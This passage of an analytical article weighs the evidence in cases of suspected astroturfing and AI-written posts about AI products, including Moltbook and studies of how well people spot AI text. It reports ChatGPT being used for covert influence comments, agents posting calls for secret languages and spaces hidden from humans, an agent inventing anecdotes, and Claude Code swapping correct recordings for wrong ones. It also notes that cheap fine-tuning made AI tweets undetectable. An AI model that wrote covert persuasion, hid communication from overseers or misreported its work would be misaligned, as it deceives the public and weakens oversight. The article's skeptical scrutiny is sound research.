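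Cyabra also did not show that AI wrote the comments. Their identical wording suggests, if anything, that they were copied and pasted, since a chatbot could easily have varied each one. The suggestion that the Chinese government was involved is based on a resemblance to other Chinese networks.

The model's abilities were real. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so outsiders could run and test it themselves. The cost of developing it was more contentious and harder for outsiders to check. Anyone who dismissed R1 because bots were praising it would have judged its abilities less accurately than someone who believed the bots.

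It is also hard to attribute the fall in Nvidia's shares to the fake accounts. Cyabra found that they were most active on 3 February, a week after the fall. The activity that Graphika described came earlier, and discussion of DeepSeek on X rose steeply over the weekend before the crash. But investors could see the download chart and try the model themselves, and neither firm traced any trades or downloads to the posts.

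### The switch to Codex, September 2025

In early September 2025, r/ClaudeCode, a Reddit forum for users of Anthropic's coding tool, filled with posts from people announcing that they had moved to OpenAI's Codex. On 8 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared some of the posts on X. In *Sam Altman says that bots are making social media feel ‘fake’*, Bort (2025) reported for TechCrunch that Altman had assumed the posts were "all fake/bots", even though he knew that Codex was growing strongly and that the trend was real.

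Altman then listed the reasons why real posts might look fake:

- People have picked up turns of phrase from chatbots.
- Those who spend all day online drift towards the same opinions at the same time.
- Excitement about AI swings between despair and triumph.
- Platforms reward posts that get a reaction, and some creators earn money from them.
- Other companies had astroturfed OpenAI, which had made him more suspicious.
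- Some of the posters probably were bots.

Most of this list concerns real people. The item about chatbot phrasing has some research behind it. Lake (2025), in *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI*, cites researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development who found a surge in words such as "delve" in the 18 months after ChatGPT's release. They studied hundreds of thousands of YouTube videos and podcast episodes as well as written texts, so the change wasn't only due to people pasting in chatbot output.

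No one produced evidence of bots in this case. Altman did not identify a suspicious account or say which companies had astroturfed OpenAI or how he knew. Bort wrote that there was no evidence of astroturfing, though it was possible. Her sentence follows Altman's complaint about rivals, so she may have meant their alleged astroturfing rather than the Codex posts. She thought a substantial number of Reddit posts probably came from bots or from people using chatbots, and cited an estimate by the security firm Imperva that more than half of internet traffic in 2024 was non-human. But traffic includes programs that only read pages, so the figure is very weak evidence of who posts on a forum for programmers.

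The server faults that had been making Claude worse since August also gave many people a good, ordinary reason to leave at the same time. Anthropic did not finish fixing the misrouted requests on its own platforms until 16 September, so some users may still have been getting bad answers on the day Altman posted. When many people experience the same fault, they make similar complaints without anybody organising them. Users on OpenAI's own forums had criticised the company in much the same way after it released GPT-5 that summer, and Altman had conceded that the rollout had gone badly.

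Altman could believe in the trend while distrusting the posts because he had OpenAI's usage figures. The forum's readers could rely only on the posts and the word of Altman, whose company sells Codex.

Hacker News users had a similar argument in March 2026. A new account whose name ended in "cc" had posted a few sentences about loving programming again at 60 because of Claude Code, and the post received about 800 points. In *Can we talk about AI Astroturfing?*, the user overgard called the post and its score suspicious, and others pointed out that the poster had never joined the discussion. Another user asked why Anthropic would run a secret campaign and then put the product's initials in the username. An older programmer admitted to upvoting the post without reading it because they related to the title, so at least one vote was real, but nobody offered proof either way about the others.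 The post provides almost no evidence of what Claude Code can do, because people can enjoy using a mediocre tool.

### The UI Bakery accounts

Reddit users who suspect a campaign can learn more by checking what the accounts posted before. In GreenFlux's *Agentic Astroturfing Hits Reddit, UI Bakery Campaign Discovered*, apparently from early 2026, a blogger looked up the month's top posts mentioning UI Bakery, a tool for building internal business software. All five came from accounts with similar histories, mostly three to six months old. The accounts had posted a few cat pictures or British memes, built up between about 500 and 2,000 karma (Reddit's running total of votes received), and then written about UI Bakery. Each post mentioned a competitor, often to complain that it hadn't worked. The blogger had seen more accounts like these, but some had already been banned, so he took screenshots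 of the rest.

This is the best evidence of fake accounts that an outsider produced in any of the Reddit cases, because five matching histories are less likely to be a coincidence than five similar opinions. But plenty of real Reddit users have new accounts and post about cats, and the blogger didn't check how common the pattern is among people who recommend other software. Reddit did not publish its reasons for the bans.

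His evidence about the wording is weaker. He gave the posts to ChatGPT, which found that nearly all of them described a frustration, then a disappointing rival product, then UI Bakery, and ended with a question. ChatGPT called the structure too consistent to be a coincidence. But people who recommend software usually describe a problem, what they tried and what worked, and a chatbot asked to find patterns will generally find some. Neither he nor ChatGPT established that an AI had written the posts, and he didn't test whether UI Bakery could do what the posts described.

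The blogger, Joseph Petty, joined Appsmith in 2022 and came to lead its developer relations, according to his business website, GreenFlux. Appsmith competes with UI Bakery and is one of the products the suspect posts dismissed. The article names Appsmith without mentioning that he had worked there. *GREENFLUX PORTFOLIO*, which appears to be a later profile, lists him as head of developer experience at Handsontable, which sells a spreadsheet component for web applications. A rival's employee has a motive to accuse, though Petty's screenshots do not depend on his motives. Such an employee is also likely to notice suspect posts, since following mentions of competing products is part of the job.

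Petty said he was not accusing the company and suggested that a contractor or a junior employee might have acted alone. UI Bakery does not appear to have replied in public. Petty thought the campaign was working because the surviving posts could end up in chatbots' answers, which would make it a case of answer engine optimisation. He didn't show that any chatbot had repeated them.

### Paying creators

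Much of the promotion that reporters have documented came from real people. AI companies pay people with large followings to talk about their products, often openly. Aftermath, a website critical of AI, cites a CNBC report that Microsoft and Google had paid creators between $400,000 and $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months. That figure came from one unnamed person. Megan Lieu, who posts about technology to around 400,000 followers, has worked with Anthropic to promote Claude Code, and her campaigns usually pay between $5,000 and $30,000, according to Crypto News Navigator. OpenAI also pays influencers to promote ChatGPT, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT*.

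A disclosed deal isn't astroturfing, but the resulting post still counts towards the contamination rate.

In late January 2026, the marketing team of the video company Higgsfield offered Tim Soret, a video game director in London, $200 to share its announcement of Vibe Motion, a tool that turns written prompts into animated graphics. He was to add a clip from a kit the company had prepared. Soret, who has designed graphics for years, noticed that the clips lacked the small oddities of AI video. Forbes' *Racist Videos And Payment Problems* (2026) found that some of them appeared to be templates from the stock site Envato with Higgsfield's logo pasted on, rather than AI output. Soret didn't post the clips, but other people did.

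The clips were false evidence of what Vibe Motion could do, and a reporter could show this by comparing them with the templates. They didn't show that Vibe Motion was bad, either. It is less certain whether anyone meant to deceive. Mahi de Silva, a co-founder, told Forbes that an employee had made the kit for "ideation purposes" and that the company had sent it to creators by mistake.

PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Higgsfield had offered creators from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a post. Around 9 February, X suspended the company's account, which had almost 200,000 followers. X gave no official explanation, so the suspension doesn't establish that the promotion broke any rule.

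In August, two well-known YouTubers, Haapoja and Kolder, published videos praising Higgsfield and its new Seedance 2.5 feature. Neither video was labeled as advertising. Other creators responded by posting what looked like offers from PR firms working for Higgsfield. The Verge asked the YouTubers and the company whether money had changed hands, but none of them answered (*Major YouTube creators are facing backlash for accepting AI money*). The payment is therefore alleged, whereas the $200 offer to Soret is documented. Praise for Higgsfield is also hard to treat as evidence about any particular model, because its app uses a dozen of them, including OpenAI's Sora 2.

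Jenni AI, a writing tool for students, had a larger operation on TikTok and Instagram. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, identified dozens of accounts with thousands of videos, mostly by young women who appeared to be students. The company had recruited creators with cash bonuses for videos that went viral, and none of the videos that Indicator reviewed disclosed the payment. One account warned students that an em dash "WILL get you expelled" if they used ChatGPT, and told them to use Jenni or Grammarly instead. The company also ran accounts that showed actors and employees posing as students and professors in arguments. One of these accounts had 8 million views and a surprising 6 million likes. Robert Freund, an advertising lawyer who reviewed the campaign for Indicator, thought it probably broke the US Federal Trade Commission's rules on endorsements.

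The coordination is well documented, and nothing suggests that it required AI. The claim that an em dash will get a student expelled is an exaggeration. Indicator didn't measure how many students chose Jenni because of the videos.

### Campaigns about AI companies

On 10 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, which it believed were part of covert influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* calls one group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators used ChatGPT to produce comments and images claiming that new AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. The operations also covered tariffs and spread what OpenAI describes as false claims about ChatGPT. *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* (Viviani, 2026) reports that OpenAI accuses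 a Chinese technology company of being responsible for the activity.

This case has better evidence than any other that an AI wrote the text, because the accused used OpenAI's own product to write it and OpenAI has the records. Outsiders can't inspect those records, though, and OpenAI was not neutral, since it needs data centres and some of the comments were about its chatbot. It did acknowledge that the wider debate over AI policy was legitimate. People who worry about their electricity bills aren't part of an influence operation just because it promotes the same view.

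Americans have also paid for messages about AI companies. In November 2026, the Midas Project, a group critical of AI companies, published Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* The piece found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been taking money to promote articles about AI. Many of the articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended Nvidia's sales to China. Most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship.

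The investigation found that shortened links in influencers' posts usually led first to a site called mycreator.studio, with a code for the creator and the campaign, and then to the article. Many of the final addresses contained the tag "urban_legend". Urban Legend is a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of these links also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer", with a referral link to the firm. This is strong evidence of coordination and fairly strong evidence of payment, and others can repeat the check. One post named Build American AI, a group with ties to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but in most cases the links identified only Urban Legend, which declined to comment, and not its client. These campaigns were mainly about politics, so they could affect how people feel about Anthropic without containing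 any claim about what Claude can do.

### Why proof is rare

Much of the evidence that would settle these cases exists, but different organisations hold it. Reddit and X can see which accounts share a device or network address. A chatbot's maker can see whether somebody used it to write comments, but not what people write with a rival's model. The marketing agency has the invoices, and its client can deny approving the methods. Readers can see only usernames, dates and text. When a platform bans the accounts, it often removes much of that information, which is why Petty hurried to take screenshots.

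NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies online manipulation, bought fake engagement itself so it would know which accounts were fake. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 items across seven platforms. The platforms removed slightly more than half of the accounts the centre identified, the highest rate since these tests began. Even when investigators know which accounts are fake, a large share stay up, so the small number of proven campaigns for AI models is weak evidence that such campaigns are rare.

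It is even harder to document that the posts changed anyone's judgement. Researchers would have to compare people who saw the posts with similar people who didn't, and nobody did that in any of these cases. Download figures and revenue can't replace that comparison, because a product can also attract users by being good.

In the table, "alleged" means that somebody has published evidence or a specific accusation that falls short of proof.

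| Case | Accounts fake or coordinated? | Text written by AI? | Capability claim false? | Judgement changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Partly: open state accounts documented; Cyabra's count of fakes unverified | Not shown | No: the model's abilities were real | Not shown |
| Posts about switching to Codex, September 2025 | Suspected, no evidence | Suspected, no evidence | Not shown; Claude did have faults | Not shown |
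| "Coding at 60" post, March 2026 | Suspected, no evidence | Not shown | No testable claim | Not shown |
| UI Bakery, early 2026 | Alleged, with account histories | Not shown | Not tested | Not shown |
| Higgsfield's clips, early 2026 | Real creators; payment offer documented | Not shown | Yes, for the demonstration: some clips were stock templates | Not shown |
| Jenni AI videos | Yes: paid and undisclosed | Not shown | Exaggerated warnings; product not tested | Not shown |
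| ChatGPT accounts banned in June 2026 | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes, according to OpenAI | Alleged: OpenAI calls claims about ChatGPT false | Not shown |
| Urban Legend campaigns, 2025–26 | Coordination well supported; payment likely | Not shown for the influencers' posts | Mostly political claims | Not shown |

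## When a post's authorship is taken as proof of capability

Readers sometimes treat the authorship of a text as evidence of what AI can do. They conclude that AI is persuasive because an AI wrote a persuasive essay, or that agents have aims of their own because one called for a secret language without being told to. If they are wrong about who wrote the text or what prompted it, they will probably be wrong about the capability too. The fake customers and the author of the food-delivery hoax wanted to pass for ordinary people, but in early 2026 some people also had reasons to pass for AI.

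### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents could post and people could only watch. Its founder, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, built it with the help of his own agent. Many agents on the forum ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model manage files and send messages on its owner's computer. Owners typically gave an agent a few personality traits and told it to join.

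Within days, Moltbook had posts about a religion called Crustafarianism and about overthrowing humanity, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, called the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

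Posts about secrecy attracted the most alarm. One proposed a language that only agents could understand, and another asked for private spaces away from human observers. *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) quotes a New York Post headline about bots "plotting humanity's downfall".

These posts would have been weak evidence of a plot even if agents had written every word unprompted. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, told Huamani that language models have learned from Reddit posts and science fiction about AI. An agent told to post on Moltbook will therefore produce something like a Reddit comment full of science-fiction clichés. Kahn (2026) adds that the models on the site had finished training and were not learning from their exchanges (*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*).

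Kahn compares the episode with an experiment in which Facebook researchers trained bots to bargain over books, hats and balls. The bots had no incentive to stick to English and drifted into an efficient shorthand. The researchers changed the set-up because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. Newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down after they invented a language, and many implied that it had done so out of fear. The public was right that bots had written the text but still drew the wrong conclusion from it.

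### People posing as agents

The easiest way to get a dramatic post onto Moltbook was to ask an agent for one. The Daily Dot reported that one X user published screenshots of himself directing his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". People could also post without going through an agent. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that the site's database was open, including the keys that agents used to identify themselves, so anyone who found the keys could post as any agent. Gal Nagli of Wiz could also edit existing posts, and said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written one.

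The population figures were no more reliable. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* counted about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents each. Nagli, a security researcher, had told his own agent to register a million accounts. If the total includes those accounts, they make up about two thirds of it.

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. 9to5Mac reported that two led to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist. MIT Technology Review found that a person pretending to be a bot had written the post Karpathy shared, which called for private spaces (Business Today, 2026).

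Stewart's finding leaves some doubt about who wrote the post. An app seller who owns an agent has an obvious motive to make it ask for private messaging, but the agent may still have written the post itself. Stewart himself thought the site held a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics people had chosen. MIT Technology Review's finding about Karpathy's screenshot is more direct because it concerns who wrote the words.

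Cobus Greyling, who works for a company that builds agents for businesses, holds that nothing on the site happened "without explicit human direction" (cited in Schneier, 2026, *On Moltbook*). That is true of setting up an agent, but it is probably too strong for individual posts. OpenClaw can wake an agent on a schedule, and the agent can then decide what to post without a new instruction.

A post that an agent composed alone could also be false. One owner complained that his agent had described a conversation with "its human" that never took place, and guessed that 90% of the anecdotes on the site were invented. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes an agent's story that matched one a person had told on Reddit eight months earlier, including the assistant's name, Emma. The agent's story had looked invented because it was set in the previous year, and the agent software was barely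 a month old. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, couldn't tell whether the agent had retained the story or its owner had suggested it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Alexander proposed asking whether a post has real causes, for example whether an agent that complains about being made to work on a cryptocurrency site is actually working on one. This is a better question than whether the agent "really" minds, because somebody can check the answer.

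### Telling agents from owners by their timing

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two kinds of activity using the times of posts. OpenClaw agents have a "heartbeat": they wake at set intervals, four hours or more for Moltbook, look at the site and decide whether to post. An owner can prompt an agent at any time, which should make its posts less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

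CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Suppose an agent posts five times, with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The coefficient of variation (CoV) of those gaps is about 0.2. If the gaps are instead 6, 12 and 12 minutes and then 15½ hours, the average is still four hours but the CoV is about 1.7. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

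The data covered 226,938 posts from the first two weeks and 55,932 agents. Only 9,838 of the agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for a classification.

| Category | Agents | Share of the 9,838 | Share of all 55,932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous (CoV below 0.5) | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Unclear (0.5 to 1.0) | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced (above 1.0) | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
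| Too few posts to classify | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The method therefore gave a definite answer for about 12% of the agents. Press reports that most of Moltbook was human may be right, but the 54.8% figure doesn't establish that.

It's also unclear how well the labels reflect human involvement. OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, so a laptop that sleeps at night could make an agent post irregularly even if nobody intervenes. An owner could also tell an agent once to keep promoting secret languages, and it would then do so every four hours. Li had no posts of known origin to check the labels against, and found no significant association between timing and promotional or similar wording.

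To confirm the method, Li relied mainly on what happened after the security breach, when the site went offline and reset every agent's login. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. Li attributes this to attentive owners reconnecting their agents by hand. But Li also reports a surge in autonomous agents over the three days after the restart, and says this happened because they came back before the human operators. The two explanations can't both be right, so the restart is poor confirmation of the method. The length of the outage is also uncertain. Li puts it at 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart.

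Li's most quoted finding is that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three of them (consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion) began with irregular accounts, and Li attributes these to people. Li also attributes anti-human content to people, although the first account to post it was in the unclear range, because such content fell from 0.43% of posts before the breach to 0.06% afterwards. Li could not classify the accounts behind the other two themes by timing. An earlier version of the paper, which Complex quotes, attributed only three themes to people.

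Neither argument is strong. If 15.3% of agents count as autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous agent about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The fall in anti-human posts may only mean that the topic had become less popular. Use of the phrase "my human", which the site's instructions suggested to agents, fell almost fourfold over the same period, a larger drop than for consciousness or Crustafarianism.

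The timing of activity also gives some support for human involvement. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that activity peaked during American and European business hours, although owners' computers are also more likely to be switched on then. Together with the open database and the screenshots, this makes it likely that people shaped much of what went viral, but how much agents did on their own is still unknown.

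Karpathy retreated within days, calling the site a "dumpster fire" and advising people not to run the software on their own computers (Fortune (2026)). According to Futurism, he also admitted that he might have been "overhyping" it. He accepted that much of the content was spam or fake, but maintained that nobody had connected so many agents through one shared, lasting forum before. His point about scale holds up fairly well despite the inflated registrations. Brach and colleagues found 34,905 accounts that had written at least one post in the first 12 days, while a well-known Stanford experiment in 2023 had used 25 agents. But that scale isn't evidence that any of the agents could plan an uprising or wanted to.

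### "Something Big Is Happening"

Two weeks after Moltbook opened, AI authorship became an issue in a different way. On 10 February 2026, Matt Shumer, the AI entrepreneur whose praise of Anthropic's Fable later appeared in Axios, posted an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". The essay, nearly 5,000 words long, compared the moment with February 2020, just before Covid disrupted daily life. X's view counter, which is not very reliable, showed 73 million views two days later and eventually passed 80 million.

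The essay rests largely on personal testimony. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a shortened version for Fortune, Shumer (2026) wrote, "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job." He said he would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and return to find it finished. By his account, the AI had written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through it and fixed the problems it found. When he tested the result, it was "usually perfect". He said he had spent that Monday this way.

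Readers soon accused him of having an AI write the essay, and he agreed that one had helped. In QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), a copy of an interview in New York magazine's Intelligencer, he says he gave the AI articles he admired, told it where he agreed and disagreed, and had it interview him twice. The first round of questions took him more than an hour. TBPN's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026) adds that the AI was Claude, and that he wrote a first draft himself after hours of discussion, then brought Claude back for criticism and wording. If that is accurate, the essay was an AI-assisted post rather than synthetic commentary. In the Fortune version, he thanks three human reviewers and recommends Claude to readers, but doesn't say that Claude helped with the essay.

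People drew opposite conclusions from the AI's involvement. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* quotes the editor Jeffrey Bilbro, who called the essay "AI-generated word salad" from someone with a vested interest in hype. The Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle replied that if AI-generated word salad could convince so many people that AI would be hugely disruptive, they should consider that disruption more likely. Shumer similarly said that an essay that had AI help and reached millions was "clearly good enough".

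### Does AI authorship discredit the testimony?

Bilbro's objection about money is much stronger than his other one. Shumer runs a company that sells AI writing tools, has invested in AI infrastructure, and uses the essay to invite readers to follow him for advice on which model to use. These facts would matter just as much if he had written every word himself.

Claude's involvement has less bearing on whether the events happened. Whether Shumer came back to a finished app that Monday doesn't depend on who wrote the sentence about it. But a chatbot can strengthen a claim while polishing it, and an outsider can't tell whether Shumer or Claude chose the words "usually perfect". Shumer is responsible for them either way because he approved them.

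Much of the dispute is about the word "usually". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, objected that Shumer gave no data on how often the systems build complex apps without errors. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus also pointed out that Shumer had left out details of METR's best-known measure, which estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% chance of success. A model with a five-hour score fails about half of the tasks of that length, and the tasks are mostly in software.

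Marcus also mentioned METR's first trial, in which developers felt faster but worked more slowly, and the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted correct recordings of English sounds from her app and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were all subtly wrong. Someone who came back after four hours and clicked around might well have missed the errors and called the app finished.

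Marcus conceded that something had changed. A friend of his, a skilled programmer, said the essay matched his experience. For the past couple of months, the friend had "sometimes" been able to give an AI a description, leave it alone and get the right answer. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right*, likewise accepted that AI could complete long, complex tasks at great speed, but they rejected Shumer's alarm. These people agree that an AI can build an app unattended, but they have no success rate. Models have improved a great deal since, which supports Shumer's forecast more than it supports his description of that Monday.

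Marcus's other reason for caution was Shumer's record. In 2024 Shumer presented a language model, Reflection 70B, as the best open model in the world. Outside testers could not reproduce the results, and some people accused him of fraud. Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself. Marcus describes the claims as "apparently exaggerated". This record is a good reason to give less weight to a claim that rests on Shumer's word alone, though it doesn't make the later essay false. Testers could check the claims about Reflection 70B by running the model, but they can't repeat the essay's app example because the app is unnamed and its description is unpublished.

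### Does it support the thesis?

McArdle's argument has some merit. Shumer expected AI to take over writing, among other jobs, and a popular essay written with AI help is modest evidence that AI is useful for writing. But people have always spread alarming essays without AI. If the essay could easily have gone viral even in a world where AI wasn't going to change much, its success is weak evidence that upheaval is coming. Many of its views also came from people sharing it to argue with it.

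The essay is even weaker evidence for its central claim because Shumer wrote it with help from a different AI than the one that had impressed him. He credited GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, with showing him that AI had reached a turning point, but he used Claude for the essay because he thought Codex was worse at prose. Readers therefore could not judge Codex's ability to build an app from the quality of the writing.

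He also describes being much more involved in the writing than in the programming. He says he could describe an app and walk away, but for the essay he answered questions for over an hour, argued with the model for several more hours and wrote a draft. That fits his view that models were further ahead in code than in other fields, but it means the essay is not an example of an AI doing the job alone.

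Marcus quoted another friend who asked why Shumer hadn't simply had an AI write the piece. One critic faulted Shumer for writing the essay himself and another dismissed it as machine-written, but neither had checked how he made it.

### When a text counts as a demonstration

A text is evidence of what a model can do only if the reader knows how it was produced. The reader needs to know the prompt, because an agent that writes a manifesto at its owner's request has followed an instruction, while the same manifesto written in response to "post something" would reveal more about the model's habits. The reader also needs to know what people changed afterwards, because a few corrections by an expert can turn a failed answer into a good one.

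The number of attempts matters because one success can come from an unreliable model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of producing at least one success in 20 attempts. Someone who posts only that success has shown that the model can do the task, but not that it usually does.

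Selection has the same effect when many people make the attempts. If one Moltbook post in 10,000 had looked sinister by chance, Li's collection would have contained about 23 such posts, enough to keep screenshots circulating for a week. Ordinary posts were much duller. When Brach and colleagues used software to classify the emotions in about 232,000 posts, anger was the main emotion in only 63.

| What a reader needs to know | Viral Moltbook posts | Shumer's essay, as a sample of AI writing | Shumer's account of his apps |
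|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Usually unknown; the site also suggested topics | Described in outline | Paraphrased |
| Human edits | Unknown; people could write posts themselves | A human draft, with AI criticism and wording; proportions unknown | None needed, according to Shumer |
| Number of attempts | More than 200,000 posts in two weeks | Hours of revision; number of versions unknown | Not given |
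| Selection | Viewers shared the most alarming posts | It became an example because it went viral | He chose the example himself |

A genuine, complete log of the session could fill many of these gaps. It would not correct for selection, because the person who publishes a log has usually chosen it from several. Citing Shumer's 80 million views involves the same kind of selection, because people don't cite the AI-assisted essays that hardly anyone read.

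## How well people recognise AI-written posts

Researchers have often tested how well people recognise AI-written text, typically by asking participants to sort a mix of human and AI texts. With equal numbers of each, guessing gets half of them right. On short online posts, most groups score between 50% and 66%. A few people who work with AI text all the time do far better, at least on longer articles.

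### Tweets, threads and reviews

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) asked 250 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, whether a person or an AI had written each tweet they were shown. The human tweets dated from before March 2022, when few people could have used AI to write them, and covered divisive subjects such as Brexit, abortion and Covid-19. Participants were right 61.2% of the time when the AI tweets came from GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024.

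In a separate test, the AI tweets came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on 2,000 real tweets. Accuracy fell to 53.9%. The ordinary model's tweets were long and full of emojis, and seldom included links or mentioned other users. Fine-tuning removed most of these differences. It took three hours at most and cost between 3 cents and $26, depending on the model, so anyone who sells comments for a living could afford it. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also did no better than guessing on the fine-tuned model's tweets.

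Whole conversations are only slightly easier to recognise. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people a real Reddit post with two conversations side by side, one made up of the genuine replies and the other written by an AI with the same number of comments. The 203 participants who passed the attention checks picked the human conversation in 61% of 1,205 comparisons. They scored 66% against GPT-4o but 56% against Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model that anyone can download. Recognition is harder on a real forum, where readers aren't told that exactly one of two conversations is human.

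The researchers had expected longer conversations to be easier to judge, but found no steady trend. Participants did best with eight comments, and with 16 they were close to guessing, perhaps because they lost concentration. When asked what had helped, most of the 58 people who got at least 80% right mentioned style, describing the AI comments as humourless, formal or too polite. But these 58 may have been mostly lucky. Participants made about six comparisons each, and if all of them had been equally skilled, roughly 50 would have scored that high by chance.

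People do worse with product reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave 288 British adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real Amazon reviews, and OpenAI's o1, another 2024 model, wrote the rest, with instructions to vary the length, use some slang and make occasional typing mistakes. Participants were right 50.8% of the time. They judged 35.8% of the AI-written reviews to be fake, and 34.2% of the real ones. Confident participants were no more accurate than doubtful ones, and people who knew AI tools well did no better than people who had never used them.

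The more stars a review gave, the more often participants judged it to be fake, so they were wrong more often about highly rated real reviews and right more often about highly rated AI-written ones. They apparently treated glowing praise as suspicious whoever had written it. If readers of AI forums do the same, they will doubt customers who are honestly delighted with a new model and believe planted complaints about a rival company's model.

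Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help much either. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) tested 252 British adults on answers to medical questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum whose moderators verify the doctors. Each participant read three answers about diabetes or back pain, written either by a doctor or by GPT-3.5, which was already a very old model. Half of the participants had the condition or lived with someone who did. Half had also received brief training, with feedback on three practice answers and notes on signs of AI such as repetition. Neither experience nor training made a detectable difference, although with only three answers per person the test could have missed a modest effect. Similarly, a programmer who uses Claude Code every day may be good at spotting false claims about it but no better than others at recognising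 machine-written comments.

### A newer model and lighter editing

All the models in those tests date from 2024 or earlier. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) used a more recent one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with Gemma 3 4B, a small model they ran on their own computer. The models also had a different task, editing posts that people had written, so most of the resulting posts are closer to AI-assisted posts than to synthetic commentary.

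In a study by Joos and colleagues, 214 participants each read four LinkedIn-style posts, one original and three edited. They later rated how much they agreed that a person had written each post without AI. They were right in 49.1% of cases, or 56.5% excluding "don't know" answers. The researchers concluded that readers could barely tell the difference.

That conclusion is probably too pessimistic. Participants tended to assume that a person had written a post, which lowered their score because three quarters of the posts were edited. Excluding "don't know" answers, they suspected AI in 50% of the edited posts but only 25% of the originals. With equal numbers of each, the same people would have scored about 63%.

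Asking the models to make a post suit LinkedIn without sounding like AI didn't make the posts harder to spot. Readers spotted 44.6% of them, compared with 38.7% after a plain request to "refine this post". When the models were asked to add one idea that the original didn't contain, readers spotted the posts most often, at 48.6%, but also rated them as more trustworthy than the plainly refined ones. This is a concern for bug reports, because a chatbot that adds a plausible detail to a user's complaint could make it more convincing and less accurate.

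Readers spotted Claude's edits more often than those of the much smaller Gemma (48.9% against 37.2%), just as they had found GPT-4o's Reddit comments easier to recognise than Llama's. A more capable model is therefore not automatically harder to spot. One possible reason is that companies train their chatbots to be clear and courteous, which can look odd on a forum. None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026, and readers would not necessarily do worse with them. But the fine-tuned tweets are a better guide to what readers would face from somebody trying to fool them.

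The content of a text also affects whether people suspect that AI wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which used models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, participants recognised 58.6% of AI-written texts that were false but only 44.6% of those that were true. Readers may have treated implausible claims as a sign of AI authorship, confusing whether a text was true with what wrote it. An automated account that repeated the real complaint about Thai characters in Claude's answers would probably attract less suspicion than one that made an implausible claim.

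### Five readers who were almost always right

The best result comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), which tested five freelancers who regularly used AI for writing or editing. They read 300 non-fiction articles, each under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro wrote the other half under matching headlines. The readers' majority vote was wrong about one of the 300. Paraphrasing the AI articles, or rewriting them to sound more human, did not fool the majority.

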